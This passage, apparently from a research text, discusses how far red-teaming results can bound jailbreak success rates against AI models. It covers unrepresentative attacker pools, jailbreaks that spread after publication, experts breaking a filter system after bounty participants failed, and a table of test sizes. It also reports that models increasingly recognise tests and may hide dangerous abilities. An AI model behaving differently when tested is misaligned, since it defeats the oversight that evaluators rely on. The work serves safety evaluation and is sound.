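All these methods assume that later attackers resemble the ones in the test. Suppose only a closed group knows a certain attack technique, and none of its members are in the test pool. Raising the number of test attackers from 300 to 30,000 could lower the bound from 1% to 0.01%, but the share of real attackers who know the technique would stay the same. Kaur states formally that without an assumption linking the test population to the real one, a clean result places no upper limit on the real failure rate. Anthropic's two-filter system is a practical example, because experts broke it after its bounty participants had failed.

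Kaur also found that the prompts in two standard attack lists were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 messages from real users. This evidence is limited because most of those users were not attacking anything. A fair comparison would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

Attackers also learn after the test ends. If ten people in 100,000 can find a jailbreak and one of them publishes it, the share who can succeed may rise from 0.01% to nearly 100% overnight, with no change to the model. Testing with more attackers makes the developer more likely to find that jailbreak first, but it does not affect how fast the method spreads.

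The bound applies only to the version of the model that people attacked. A developer who replaces the model every month would need 299 new failed attacks each month to keep claiming a success rate below 1%, or a good reason to think that the change made no difference. Even an unchanged model can behave differently in deployment than in the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If a model recognises the test, adding attackers would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested.

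### Matching the test to the claim

The numbers below use 95% confidence and assume a reliable judge.

| Claim the developer wants to make | Test it needs | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of attackers like these can succeed | 299 independent attackers with no success, or 473 with one | The population is stated and the sample is random |
| Fewer than 0.1% can succeed | 2,995 independent attackers with no success | As above |
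| Fewer than 5% of experts can succeed | 59 independent experts with no success, each with enough time | The screening identifies the right skills |
| The average attempt rarely succeeds | Many attackers with a few attempts each, analysed with a beta-binomial model | An estimate of ρ from a target that sometimes fails |
| The new version halves a 1% failure rate | About 3,700 independent trials on each version | The same attackers, rules and judge for both |
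| A capable attacker who adapts will probably fail | Several separate expert campaigns, with full knowledge of the defence | The same attackers usually break a model known to be unsafe |
| This pool has found most of what it can find | A record of who found each failure, with few found only once | A consistent rule for what counts as the same failure |
| Only a certain number of failures remain | Two or more teams that work in different ways | No large blind spot in common |
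| The risk stays low with 100 times as many queries | Elicitation probabilities for about 1,000 queries, with a margin of at least a factor of ten | Later queries come from the same source |
| Nobody will succeed | 58 attackers tested for each one expected, which is rarely feasible | Attackers and target never change |
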